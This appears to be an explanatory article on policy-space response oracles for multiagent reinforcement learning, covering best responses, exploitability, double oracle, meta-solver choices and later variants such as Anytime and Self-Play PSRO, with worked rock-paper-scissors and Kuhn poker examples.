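# Policy-space response oracles and the best-response assumption

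## Games, equilibria and best responses

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is a method for training AI agents that compete or cooperate with other agents. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind introduced it in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) as a generalisation of several older procedures. The method keeps a collection of policies for each player. In each round, it trains a new policy to do as well as possible against a mixture of the other side's existing policies, then adds it to the collection. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveys the method's uses, which include auction design and a version of the board game Stratego. Algorithms that borrow from PSRO have reached expert level in the video game StarCraft II.

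In game theory, a best response is a strategy that does as well as possible against a given opponent. Most of the method depends on this idea, as do the main objections to the method.

### Payoffs and policies

A game in the theorist's sense has two or more players, a set of strategies for each of them, and a payoff function that gives every player a number for each combination of strategies. The number records how much the player values the outcome. It can stand for money, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* also mentions being the winner, or feeling guilty. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the player who chooses the row receives:

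| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The other player receives the same number with the sign reversed, so the game is zero-sum. In a general-sum game, the players' payoffs need not cancel. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, which Murphy (2025) works through in *Reinforcement Learning*. Two suspects in separate cells can each stay silent or implicate the other. If both stay silent, they serve one year each, and if both talk, they serve three. If only one talks, the talker goes free and the silent one serves five years. The suspects' interests partly conflict, but both would rather serve one year than three, and two players in a zero-sum game can never both prefer the same outcome to another.

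A policy is a complete rule for how an agent acts in every situation of a game. Game theorists usually say "strategy" and machine-learning researchers "policy" for the same thing. In rock-paper-scissors a policy is little more than a choice of move, but in a game with several steps it is much larger. Kuhn poker, for example, is a toy game with three cards, one card per player and at most one bet. For each of the three cards, the first player must decide whether to bet at the start and whether to call if the opponent bets after a check. That makes six yes-or-no decisions and therefore 2⁶ = 64 policies without any randomness. The second player also has 64, so the game fits into a payoff table like the one above, with 4,096 cells instead of nine.

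Any finite game with several steps can be converted into a table in this way, but Lanctot and colleagues point out that the table is exponentially larger than the game. Nobody writes out the full table for full-scale poker. PSRO instead uses a small table that covers only the policies trained so far.

A player may also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over policies from which the player draws one. The relevant payoff is then the expected payoff, the average over the draws.

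### Best responses and equilibria

Suppose an opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Rock earns 0 on average against this opponent, paper earns ½ − ¼ = ¼, and scissors earns −½ + ¼ = −¼. Paper is the best response, which is the policy that earns the most against a given opponent policy or mixture of policies.

An opponent's strategy can have more than one best response. In rock-paper-scissors, every policy earns 0 on average against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, so every policy is a best response. Randomising never earns more than the best single policy against a fixed opponent, because the payoff of a mixture is an average of the payoffs of its parts. A training procedure can therefore search for a single best-response policy and leave the mixing to a separate step.

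A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, each of which is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Rock-paper-scissors has exactly one, in which both players choose each move with probability one third. If either played rock more often than the other moves, the opponent would do better by switching to paper. Every game with finitely many players and policies has at least one equilibrium once players may randomise, a result that the survey *Game Theory in Defence Applications* restates.

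An equilibrium need not be a good outcome, and a game can have more than one. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both suspects to talk, and each serves three years instead of the one year they would have served if both had stayed silent. Murphy also gives the example of a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about opera and football. Both going to the opera is an equilibrium, and so is both going to football, so knowing the equilibria does not tell either of them where to go.

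In two-player zero-sum games, unlike in games generally, a player who uses an equilibrium strategy is guaranteed to earn, on average, at least a fixed amount called the value of the game (0 in rock-paper-scissors), whatever the opponent does.

### Reinforcement learning and self-play

For games too large to solve by calculation, researchers usually use reinforcement learning. An agent observes its situation, takes an action and from time to time receives a numerical reward. The learning procedure adjusts the agent's policy, now usually a neural network, so that actions that led to more reward become more probable. The aim is a policy with the highest expected total reward. Many standard methods assume that the environment's rules stay the same, but other learning agents violate this assumption because they are part of each agent's environment and keep changing. Holding the other agents' policies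 fixed leaves an ordinary single-agent problem, and *Approximate exploitability* (2020) states explicitly that the optimal policy in that problem is the best response to the fixed opponents.

The simplest choice of opponent is the agent's own latest version, and training this way is called self-play. IBM researchers used self-play for backgammon in 1992, and AlphaZero later used it to reach superhuman strength in chess and Go.

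Training an agent against itself fails in rock-paper-scissors. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), an account of its StarCraft II agent, describes the sequence. An agent that prefers rock trains against itself and switches to paper, because paper beats rock. The next version switches to scissors, and the one after that returns to rock. Each version beats the one before it, but the training makes no overall progress.

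In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) identify the assumption that fails here, which is that an agent that beats the latest version will also beat all the earlier ones. The assumption holds in what they call a transitive game, where each agent *v* has a rating *f*(*v*) and the result of *v* against *w* is *f*(*v*) − *f*(*w*). In a cyclic game no such rating exists, and an agent's losses to some opponents exactly offset its wins against others. They prove that every symmetric zero-sum game between two agents is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, and remark that few games are purely one or the other.

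Self-play should therefore do worse in some games than in others. In two games about dividing limited resources between contests, Balduzzi and colleagues found that training against mixtures of earlier agents greatly outperformed self-play. They chose those games because they are highly cyclic, so the results don't show how large the gap is in games in general. Murphy notes that self-play provably reaches an equilibrium in zero-sum games where nothing is hidden. It can fail to do so in games with hidden information, such as poker, or with general-sum payoffs. Simultaneous moves have the same effect as hidden information, since neither player knows the other's choice when making their own.

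### Exploitability

A rock-paper-scissors agent that always switches to the move that beats its previous version wins every game against that version, but it would lose every game to an opponent who plays the right counter-move. Win rates against familiar opponents can therefore be badly misleading, so researchers prefer to measure how much a best-responding opponent could gain.

Write π for the policies of all players together, π_i for player *i*'s own policy, π_{−i} for everyone else's, and u_i for player *i*'s expected payoff. The amount that player *i* could gain by switching to a best response, while the others stay as they are, is

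$$\delta_i(\pi) = \max_{\pi_i'} u_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi).$$

This is the best-response payoff minus the current payoff. It is never negative, and it is zero for every player exactly when π is a Nash equilibrium. Adding it up over the players gives a quantity called NashConv:

$$\text{NashConv}(\pi) = \sum_i \delta_i(\pi).$$

Suppose both players use the rock-heavy mixture from before, with half rock and a quarter each of paper and scissors. Each earns 0, by symmetry, but could earn ¼ by switching to paper, so NashConv is ¼ + ¼ = ½. If both always played rock, NashConv would be 2, since each could win every game by switching to paper.

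Papers define exploitability in two ways, which differ by a factor of two in two-player games. Lanctot and colleagues use the sum, NashConv, and note that it is called exploitability in the two-player setting. Bighashdel and colleagues and *Easy as ABCs* (2024) do the same. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which documents a software library of games and learning algorithms, instead defines exploitability as NashConv divided by the number of players, and Murphy also takes the average. The rock-heavy pair thus has an exploitability of ½ under the first definition and ¼ under the second. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), which attempted to reproduce published results, had to account for this difference. The original works reported one measure or the other, sometimes in thousandths of a blind (a forced bet in poker) per hand, and the reproduction converted everything to the averaged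 scale.

The term is also used for one player's strategy alone. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) takes what a best-responding opponent earns against the strategy and subtracts what that opponent would earn in equilibrium. For the rock-heavy mixture this gives ¼ − 0 = ¼. In a two-player zero-sum game the two players' figures add up to NashConv, so the definitions are consistent as long as the reader knows which one is being used. The one-sided version is the natural measure of how safe a single finished agent is.

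A low score is less informative outside zero-sum games. It means no player can gain much by switching policy, but Murphy shows with a small example that the payoffs of such near-equilibria can be very different from those of the true equilibrium.

Computing any of these numbers exactly requires an exact best response, which is feasible only in fairly small games. *NashDreamer* (2026), which presents a method for games with hidden information, queries the trained policy in every situation that a player can distinguish and then computes the best response over the full game tree. *NashPG* (2025) does the same for Kuhn poker and for Leduc poker, a slightly larger game with six cards. For bigger games, it trains a new agent from scratch to exploit the finished policy and records how much that agent wins. The agent may miss weaknesses, so its winnings give only a lower bound, as Bighashdel and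 colleagues note of approximate best responses generally. Low winnings may therefore reflect a weak exploiter rather than a strong policy.

### Two assumptions under one name

Critics who say that PSRO "assumes best responses" may mean either of two things. They may mean it assumes that the learning procedure really finds a best response to the current mixture whenever training requires one. Or they may mean it assumes that the opponents the finished agent meets in use will themselves play best responses.

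The convergence proof depends on the claim about training. If every response is exact, and each round also computes an exact Nash equilibrium of its small table, the resulting mixtures converge to an equilibrium of the full game. In practice, reinforcement learning supplies the responses. Lanctot and colleagues described theirs as approximate from the outset, and *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) states that the procedure needs a great deal of data and has no guarantee of finding a high-quality response, especially in complex tasks. When training misses a good counter-strategy, the collection lacks a policy it should contain. An exploiter trained in the same way may well miss the same counter-strategy, and the measured exploitability will then be lower than the true value.

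The claim about opponents has a longer history. *Game Theory*, an entry on Encyclopedia.com, lists the rationality of the players among the field's standard assumptions. Real players are often less rational than this, and economists have models for such behaviour. One is quantal response, in which a player chooses better actions more often but not always. Murphy recommends the corresponding equilibrium for modelling human behaviour that departs from Nash predictions. Lanctot and colleagues distinguish their work from that tradition, saying they want more general policies rather than predictions of what people will do. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the paper on AlphaStar, cautions that StarCraft strategies discovered through self-play may not work against humans.

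Either claim can fail while the other holds. In rock-paper-scissors, a computer finds exact best responses instantly, so the claim about training holds, but the finished agent may still meet a person who plays rock too often. In a large poker game, training may leave a weakness that nobody notices until an opponent with a better search procedure finds it. Researchers can check the claim about training in a small game by computing the true best response and comparing it with the trained one. To check the claim about opponents, they have to observe how people and other agents play.

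## How the training loop works

PSRO generalises an older algorithm called double oracle, which finds an equilibrium of a large two-player zero-sum game by solving a series of small ones. McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, designed it for a robot that must cross a mapped building while an adversary watches through sensors. The robot cannot detect the sensors, so in effect, at the outset, the robot chooses its path and the adversary chooses where the sensors go. The robot's penalty grows with the distance it travels, and grows faster wherever a sensor sees it. The adversary tries to maximise the total penalty.

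The full payoff table of this game would have a row for every path and a column for every sensor placement. Two sensors and 100 possible positions already give 4,950 columns. But each side's problem is easy once the other side's choice is fixed. Given a probability for each placement, the robot's planner can work out the expected penalty for entering each part of the building, and a standard shortest-path algorithm finds the route with the lowest total. Given a probability for each path, the adversary can check every placement and choose the most damaging. A procedure that returns a best response is called an oracle, and the algorithm has one for each player.

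### Double oracle

The algorithm starts with one arbitrary path and one arbitrary placement. In each round it solves the restricted game, in which the players may use only the policies collected so far, and obtains an equilibrium mixture for each side. Each oracle then searches the full game for a best response to the other side's mixture. The algorithm adds both responses to the collections and begins the next round. It stops when neither response is new.

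In practice McMahan and colleagues stop earlier, using two bounds on the value of the game. If the robot's best path against the adversary's current mixture costs 10, the adversary can guarantee a cost of at least 10 by playing that mixture. If the most damaging placement against the robot's current mixture gives a cost of 12, the robot can keep the cost to at most 12 by playing that mixture. The value therefore lies between 10 and 12. The difference between the bounds is the NashConv of the current pair of mixtures, because it is the sum of what each side could gain by switching.

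On a map of 135 by 113 cells with 92 possible sensor placements, double oracle took 18 seconds and 30 rounds, while solving the whole game directly as a linear program took nearly two and a half hours. Part of that difference arose because the direct solver ran short of memory, but on the smallest map, where memory was not a problem, double oracle still took only 1.9 seconds and the direct solver 56.8. Many policies never enter the restricted game. For example, a path that wanders far out of its way is not a best response to any plausible arrangement of sensors, so the algorithm never adds it.

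### From double oracle to PSRO

Double oracle needs an exact best response in every round, and in a game like StarCraft nobody can compute one. Bighashdel and colleagues list three changes PSRO makes to double oracle. The response may come from any approximate method, usually reinforcement learning. The payoffs in the table are averages over simulated games. The mixture may come from any rule, called a meta-solver, and need not be an equilibrium.

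Researchers in other fields had already built parts of this loop. In co-evolution, where populations of candidate solutions evolve against each other, a population can lose a trait that would later be useful. Ficici and Pollack's "Nash memory" of 2003 dealt with this by storing the policies that make up an equilibrium of all the policies found so far. The restricted game came from empirical game-theoretic analysis, which estimates a payoff table from simulations and then solves it. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) write in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* that Schvartzman and Wellman were essentially running double oracle with reinforcement learning in 2009, on simulated auction markets and without deep neural networks. Lanctot and colleagues added deep networks and the free choice of meta-solver.

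In plain form, their loop is:

1. Give each player a population of one policy, usually one that picks its moves at random.
2. Play the existing policies against each other many times, and record each player's average payoff in a table.
3. Apply the meta-solver to the table to get a mixture for each player.
4. For each player in turn, train a new policy over many games. At the start of every game, draw a policy for each of the other players from their mixtures. Only the new policy learns.
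5. Add each new policy to its player's population.
6. Simulate the combinations that involve a new policy, and fill in the missing entries of the table.
7. Stop if the budget has run out or if no player could gain more than a small amount by leaving the current mixture. Otherwise return to step 3.

The training loop outputs a population of policies and a probability distribution over them. To play a game, the finished agent samples one policy from this distribution and uses it until the game ends.

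Each player takes the learning role once per round. All the new policies in a round train against the mixtures from step 3 and don't play each other until the simulations in step 6, so the training runs are independent and can happen in parallel. In a symmetric game, where both players have the same options and payoffs, one population can serve both players, and each round needs only one new policy. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses this shortcut. It also replaces reinforcement learning with a language model that writes each new policy as a computer program, but leaves the rest of the loop unchanged.

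### Why the other players stay fixed

Kuhn poker illustrates what the learner gains when its opponent's strategy is fixed. Each player puts in one chip and is dealt one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. A bet is one more chip. Suppose the learner holds the queen and checks, and the opponent's mixture gives equal weight to a policy that always bets and a policy that bets only with the king.

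The opponent is equally likely to hold the jack or the king. It always bets with the king and bets half the time with the jack, so after a bet it holds the king with probability ⅔. Calling then earns ⅓ × 2 − ⅔ × 2 = −⅔ on average, while folding earns −1, so the learner should call.

If the opponent were learning too, it might stop betting with the jack halfway through training. A bet would then always mean a king, so calling would lose two chips every time. Folding would be right, but the learner's earlier experience would point to the wrong action. With a frozen mixture, the probability stays at ⅔ for the whole round, and the opponent's choices are random events with fixed chances, like the shuffle of the cards. Lanctot and colleagues point out that training can therefore use any reinforcement learning algorithm.

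The problem is still not trivial, because the learner does not know which policy the opponent has drawn and can only infer it from the opponent's moves. In a longer game, a good response may start cautiously and change its play once the opponent's habits become clear, which requires a network with memory of the game so far.

A drawback of freezing is that the new policy, though good against the frozen mixture, may play very badly against anything else. The loop relies on the accumulated population and its mixture to compensate.

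### A worked example

Take rock-paper-scissors and let rock beat scissors for 2 points, while the other wins still pay 1. The payoffs to the player who chooses the row are:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −2 | 1 | 0 |

Both players start with only rock. The responses are exact and the mixture is an equilibrium of the restricted game, so the training loop is double oracle. The game is symmetric, and both players go through the same steps.

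| Round | Population | Mixture (rock, paper, scissors) | Best response | It earns | NashConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | (1, 0, 0) | Paper | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | (0, 1, 0) | Scissors | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | (¼, ½, ¼) | Any | 0 | 0 |

In round 1 the only possible mixture is all rock. Each player could gain 1 point by switching to paper, so NashConv is 2. In round 2 the players can choose between rock and paper. Paper does better than rock whatever the other player picks, so the equilibrium is all paper. Each player could then gain 1 point by switching to scissors, so NashConv is 2 again.

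By round 3 the restricted game is the full game. Let *r*, *p* and *s* be the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors. Against this mixture rock earns 2*s* − *p*, paper earns *r* − *s*, and scissors earns *p* − 2*r*. In equilibrium all three payoffs are equal, and by symmetry they are 0, so *r* = *s* and *p* = 2*r*, which gives the mixture (¼, ½, ¼). Neither player can gain by switching, so NashConv is 0.

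The score does not fall until the very end, so somebody watching the run after two rounds would see no progress, although the populations have improved. A player with only rock could lose 1 per game, while a player with rock and paper could limit the average loss to ¼ by choosing rock a quarter of the time and paper otherwise. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures progress by the least exploitable mixture that a population allows. The equilibrium of the restricted game is a different mixture, because it accounts only for opponents already in the table. Bighashdel and colleagues note that in the worst case its exploitability rises in every round until the last.

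The order in which policies are added can matter a great deal. Wellman and colleagues give a game with four policies in which adding them in numerical order produces regrets (the most that either player could gain by switching) of 3, 4, 5 and finally 0. In that game, policy 4 is both the best response to policy 1 and the equilibrium, so double oracle would finish after adding only policy 4.

### Other algorithms as special cases

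Changing only the meta-solver turns the loop into several older algorithms. Lanctot and colleagues express each of them as a rule for weighting the opponent's policies:

| Weight on the opponent's policies | Resulting algorithm |
|---|---|
| All on the newest finished policy | Iterated best response |
| All on the policy still in training | Independent reinforcement learning |
| Equal on every finished policy | Fictitious play |
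| An equilibrium of the restricted game, with two players | Double oracle |

In a symmetric game, iterated best response amounts to self-play against the latest version of the policy. In the weighted rock-paper-scissors game, it follows the same cycle as in the ordinary game, and NashConv repeats the sequence 2, 2, 4. Independent reinforcement learning does not freeze the opponents, so every player responds to policies that are still changing.

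Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, has each player respond to the other's average play so far. Equal weights reproduce it because each round adds one policy, which counts as one past play. In the example, fictitious play adds paper three times before scissors becomes an equally good response, because rock remains in the average and paper beats rock. Its NashConv falls over those rounds from 2 to 1, ⅔ and ½, while double oracle's stays at 2 after one addition and drops to 0, the exact solution, after the second.

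The repeated copies of paper matter. If the loop discarded duplicates and gave rock and paper equal weight, the best response would be paper, which the population would already contain. The population would therefore stop changing, and NashConv would stay at 1.

### Why the loop reaches an equilibrium

The loop cannot get stuck in this way if the mixture is an equilibrium and the responses are exact. Zhang and Sandholm (2024) give a short argument for this in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*.

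Suppose that in some round both players' best responses are already in their populations. Because the mixtures are an equilibrium of the restricted game, no policy in either population, including the best response, earns more than its player's current mixture. A best response earns at least as much as any policy in the full game, so neither player can gain by switching to any other policy, and the mixtures are also an equilibrium of the full game.

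Every round that has not reached an equilibrium therefore adds at least one new policy. A finite game has finitely many deterministic policies, so the loop must eventually stop. In Kuhn poker, each player has 64 such policies and starts with one, so the loop can add at most 126 policies across both players.

This argument does not require the game to be zero-sum. However, a linear program quickly finds an equilibrium of a zero-sum payoff table, whereas no efficient method is known for general-sum games. Different equilibria of a general-sum game can also give the players different payoffs, and the argument does not determine which equilibrium the loop will reach.

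The guarantee is also weak, because real games have an enormous number of policies. Even in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the loop has to add every policy, since the only equilibrium uses all three. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any meta-solver that uses only the restricted game's payoffs, and any number *N*, there is a symmetric zero-sum game with *N* policies on which the loop either fails to converge or converges only after adding all *N*.

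The loop can take many rounds even when the equilibrium is simple. Zhang and Sandholm construct a game in which two players each name a number and the larger one wins. The winner scores 1 point, or 2 if their number is larger by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both to name the largest number allowed. But because of the bonus, the best response is to name the number one above the highest in the opponent's population, so the loop climbs one number at a time. If the players spell out their numbers in *k* binary digits, the game's description grows only in proportion to *k*, but the expected number of rounds from random starting policies grows in proportion to 2*ᵏ*.

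Zhang and Sandholm also report that tens or hundreds of rounds are usually enough in practice, even for games too large to enumerate. Given their own result, a theorem about games in general is unlikely to explain this. The explanation must lie in the games people actually study, where a few policies are often enough to come close to an equilibrium.

The loop can converge without exact best responses. According to Bighashdel and colleagues, it is enough in finite games for the oracle to have a positive probability of finding a policy that gains whenever some player could gain by switching. A policy that gains against the equilibrium of the restricted game cannot already be in the population, so each success adds a new policy, which can happen only finitely many times.

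The condition is mild enough that even an oracle that ignores the opponent can satisfy it. For example, an oracle could pick rock, paper or scissors at random for a single population shared by both players. If the population starts with rock, the oracle takes 1.5 rounds on average to pick a second move and another 3 to pick the last. It therefore needs 4.5 rounds on average to add both missing moves, while the exact oracle needs two. In a game with billions of policies, the random oracle would also eventually find them all, but it would take too long to be practical.

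An inexact oracle removes the stopping test, because when no trained policy improves on the mixture, the reason may be weak training. A low measured exploitability may have the same cause. Bighashdel and colleagues mention the term "resource-bounded" Nash equilibrium for the result, meaning that no improving policy was found with the available computing effort.

### The cost of the payoff table

If each of *n* players has *K* policies, the table needs an entry for each of the *Kⁿ* combinations. Ten policies per player give 100 combinations for two players and 10,000 for four. The loop keeps the old entries, so a round that gives every player a *K*th policy has to fill in only *Kⁿ* − (*K* − 1)*ⁿ* new ones. Going from nine policies to ten requires 19 new entries for two players and 3,439 for four.

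Each entry is an average over many games. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, the standard error of the average can be as large as 0.1 after 100 games and about 0.03 after 1,000. These errors carry over to the mixture. If every entry is within ε of its true value, the payoff from switching may be ε higher than it appears and the current payoff ε lower, so a player at an equilibrium of the estimated table could gain up to 2ε by switching to another policy in the table. Wellman and colleagues tested this on 100 randomly generated auction games. With 100 samples per combination, many of the apparent equilibria were false, and the number of false equilibria fell steadily as the sample size increased to 1,000.

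Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Simulation-Free PSRO* that filling in the table takes more computation than any other part of the method. At 1,000 games per entry, the four-player example needs about 3.4 million simulated games in one round, while they estimate that training a single response takes around 10,000. With two players, the table needs 19,000 games at the same rate, which is much closer to the number needed for training. Their training estimate is also low for some settings. Lanctot and colleagues used between 25,000 and 250,000 games per round for a small version of poker. So the table clearly takes more games than training when there are many players or many rounds, but it may not in a two-player game where a response takes many games to train.

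If the game is symmetric, meaning that all four players have the same options and only the number of players using each policy matters, the 10,000 combinations shrink to 715. Lanctot and colleagues describe a parallel version of PSRO that avoids the table by updating the mixtures directly from sampled games, so memory grows with *n*²*K*² instead of *Kⁿ*. A loop that weights all policies equally needs no payoffs and can skip the simulations that estimate them, whereas computing an equilibrium of the restricted game normally requires the complete table.

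## Choosing the mixture that the next policy trains against

The loop computes a payoff table mainly so that the meta-solver can select the mixture that the next policy trains against. The standard choice is an equilibrium of the restricted game, which guarantees convergence if the responses are exact. In a large game, however, researchers stop long before convergence, and this choice may have produced poor results by then.

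### What the restricted equilibrium leaves out

McAleer, Lanier and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, give a small example. Each player chooses A, B or C, and the player who chooses the row receives:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **B** | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| **C** | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Both players start with only A. The best response is B, which wins 1 point, so NashConv is 2. Once both players have A and B, B does better than A whatever the other player picks, so in the equilibrium of the restricted game both always play B. But C beats B by 2 points, so NashConv rises to 4.

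A better mixture of the same two policies puts ⅔ on A and ⅓ on B. An opponent then earns ⅔ by playing either B or C, and NashConv is only 4/3. The restricted equilibrium puts no weight on A, the policy that should have most of it, because the calculation leaves out C. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extends the example to nine policies, and in that version double oracle's exploitability rises in every round except the last.

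A weight of zero also affects what the new policy learns. In the weighted rock-paper-scissors game, the second mixture was all paper, so the response was scissors, which loses 2 points to rock. Rock was already in the population but never appeared in training. In a game with many steps, the harm can be subtler. A poker policy that trains only against opponents who never bluff gets no practice facing bluffs, even if the population contains a policy that bluffs constantly.

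Later rounds eventually close such gaps, so the convergence proof still holds. But closing them takes extra rounds, and each round requires a new training run.

### Keeping every policy in the mixture

A meta-solver can be any rule that produces probabilities, including a quantal response equilibrium, which allows for players' mistakes. The simplest rule gives every policy the same weight. In the example, C earns 1 and B earns ½ against equal weights on A and B, so the next response is C and NashConv is 2, half its value for the restricted equilibrium.

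The drawback is that weak policies stay in the mixture permanently. After 50 rounds, the random starting policy still appears in one training game out of 51, and so does every other early policy. The learner can earn much of its reward by beating opponents that play nothing like a competent player.

Lanctot and colleagues proposed a compromise in the original PSRO paper, called projected replicator dynamics. Replicator dynamics is a model from evolutionary theory in which a type becomes more common when it does better than average. Let *x_k* be the weight on policy *k*, *u_k* the policy's payoff against the other player's current mixture, and *ū* the average payoff of the player's own mixture. Then

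$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = x_k\,(u_k - \bar{u}).$$

The solver moves both players' mixtures a small step δ in this direction, and repeats. After each step it applies a projection *P*:

$$x \leftarrow P\!\left(x + \delta\,\frac{dx}{dt}\right), \qquad x_k \ge \frac{\gamma}{K+1} \text{ for every } k.$$

The *K* trained policies and the starting policy make *K* + 1 policies in total. If any weight has fallen below the floor of γ/(*K* + 1), the projection replaces the mixture with the nearest one in which every weight is at least that large. The floors add up to γ, so the solver spreads a share γ of the weight evenly, regardless of the payoffs.

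In the example, if both players give A weight *x*, then A earns −(1 − *x*) and the average payoff is 0. The weight on A therefore changes at the rate −*x*(1 − *x*) and shrinks towards zero. With γ = 0.2 and two policies, it stops at 0.1. The learner then faces A in one game out of ten, so its return depends partly on how well it plays against A. The mixture is still easy to exploit, since C earns 1.8 against it and NashConv is 3.6.

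### Anytime PSRO

McAleer and colleagues' remedy, Anytime PSRO, chooses the mixture that is least exploitable by any policy in the full game. For player *i* with population Π_i, the mixture solves

$$\min_{\sigma \in \Delta(\Pi_i)} \; \max_{\pi_{-i}} \; u_{-i}(\sigma, \pi_{-i}),$$

where Δ(Π_i) is the set of mixtures over the population, and the maximum covers every policy the opponent could play, whether or not the loop has found it. In the example, the solution is ⅔ on A and ⅓ on B.

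With an exact solution, exploitability cannot rise from one round to the next, because each new population contains the old one and the old mixture is still available. A researcher can therefore stop after any round without ending up with a more exploitable mixture than in earlier rounds, hence the name. If each player's mixture is only within ε of the minimum, exploitability can rise by at most 2ε per round.

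Solving the problem exactly would require searching the full game, so the practical method approximates the solution. For each player, an opponent trains by reinforcement learning to exploit the current mixture, while the solver shifts the mixture's weight towards the policies that do best against that opponent. At the end of the round, the opponent's policy joins its own side's population.

This procedure needs no payoff table, but it loses part of the benefit of a frozen opponent because the mixture weights change while the learner trains. The problem is milder than when both sides learn freely, because the policies in the mixture stay fixed and their weights change gradually.

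In random games with 500 moves per player, McAleer and colleagues found that an exact version greatly outperformed double oracle. In a game where players choose points on a continuous landscape, PSRO needed roughly five million episodes to get back to the exploitability of its random initial policy, while Anytime PSRO's exploitability stayed below PSRO's throughout. In Leduc poker with neural networks, the two methods performed about equally well, although Anytime PSRO progressed more smoothly. These comparisons somewhat favor PSRO because they leave out the games it played to fill in its table (3,000 for each pair of policies in Leduc poker).

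The advantage isn't universal. In a tiny version of Battleship, McAleer and colleagues found that Anytime PSRO's exploitability varied more than PSRO's. They suspect that the rounds were too short for the mixture to settle.

Ties can also stall the loop. Against the mixture of ⅔ A and ⅓ B, policies B and C earn the same. If the oracle returned B, the population would not change, and the loop would be stuck at a NashConv of 4/3. The convergence proof therefore requires the oracle to return a best response from outside the population whenever one exists. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no built-in way to favor a new response over an equally good old one. McAleer and colleagues suggested rewarding the learner for being different but did not test this.

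### Adding a policy that randomises

Even with the best possible mixture, a loop that adds one deterministic policy at a time may need many policies. One example is a version of rock-paper-scissors with 51 moves arranged in a circle, where each move beats the one before it, loses to the one after it and draws with the rest. The only equilibrium gives every move equal weight, so the loop has to find all 51. A single stochastic policy that picks a move uniformly at random would be enough.

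This argument only works with an odd number of moves. McAleer and colleagues illustrate it with six moves and claim that the loop must add all six, but equal weight on every second move is also an equilibrium, so three can be enough.

*Self-Play PSRO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extends Anytime PSRO by adding a stochastic policy in each round alongside the usual best response. The best stochastic policy to add would be an equilibrium strategy of the full game, but finding one is the goal of the method, so the algorithm adds a rough approximation. A new policy joins the mixture at the start of the round and trains against the opponent, while the opponent trains against the mixture and the solver keeps adjusting the weights. The new policy changes as the opponent does. At the end of the round, the algorithm adds the average of the new policy's versions from that round, either by sampling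 from saved versions or by training a network to imitate them.

The new policy can learn from games that other policies play, so the method needs more computation but no extra games. Self-Play PSRO reached much lower exploitability in the early rounds of training than PSRO or Anytime PSRO in Leduc poker, small versions of Battleship and a four-round version of rock-paper-scissors. After five rounds of training on rock-paper-scissors, the averaged policies had much more weight in the final mixture than the best responses.

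Two further experiments help explain why. When McAleer and colleagues stopped adjusting the mixture during the round, the method performed much worse. The opponent then faced a fixed target and eventually stopped changing, so the new policy stopped changing too, and its average was just another deterministic policy. When they kept only the last version of the new policy instead of the average, the method still beat Anytime PSRO, but by less.

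Self-Play PSRO's gains come mostly early in training. McAleer and colleagues report that it tends to level off at a higher exploitability than Anytime PSRO, because the mixture is harder to learn while one of its members is changing. They suggest switching to Anytime PSRO partway through, but have no principled rule for when. In very large games, where nobody expects to train to convergence, the early gains may matter more than the higher plateau.

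### A worst case for every rule that uses only the table

Uniform weights, projected replicator dynamics and the restricted equilibrium use only the information in the payoff table. Zhang and colleagues' worst-case theorem applies to every such rule. For each rule, there is a game in which the loop either fails to converge or has to add every policy. This holds for any starting policy, even when every response is exact.

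The proof builds the game one policy at a time, in response to the rule's choices. At each step, the rule picks a mixture based on the payoffs fixed so far. The proof then adds a policy that beats all the earlier ones and is the best response to the current mixture, but was not a best response to any previous mixture. The last policy beats all the others, so it forms an equilibrium with itself, and the loop reaches it only after all the others. If the rule instead picks a mixture that an existing policy already exploits well enough, the proof adds nothing, and a rule that does this forever never converges.

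Zhang and colleagues show that such games need not be slow for every rule. If the equilibrium mixes *S* policies, a different rule can reach it in at most *S* + 2 rounds. But that rule uses payoffs outside the table and works only for the game in question.

The theorem thus shows that the table alone doesn't give a rule enough information to be fast in every game. It doesn't predict which rule will be slow in poker, because the proof constructs each game to defeat one particular rule.

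The theorem doesn't cover Anytime PSRO, because Anytime PSRO tests its mixture against opponents from the full game. It still trains a response to a single mixture and adds that response without checking whether the population has improved.

### Global PSRO

Zhang and colleagues add that check. Their measure is population exploitability, the lowest exploitability that any mixture of the population can achieve:

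$$\mathcal{PE}(\Pi) = \min_{\sigma \in \Delta(\Pi)} \epsilon(\sigma).$$

Here ε is the averaged form of exploitability, so the population of A and B in the earlier example scores ⅔.

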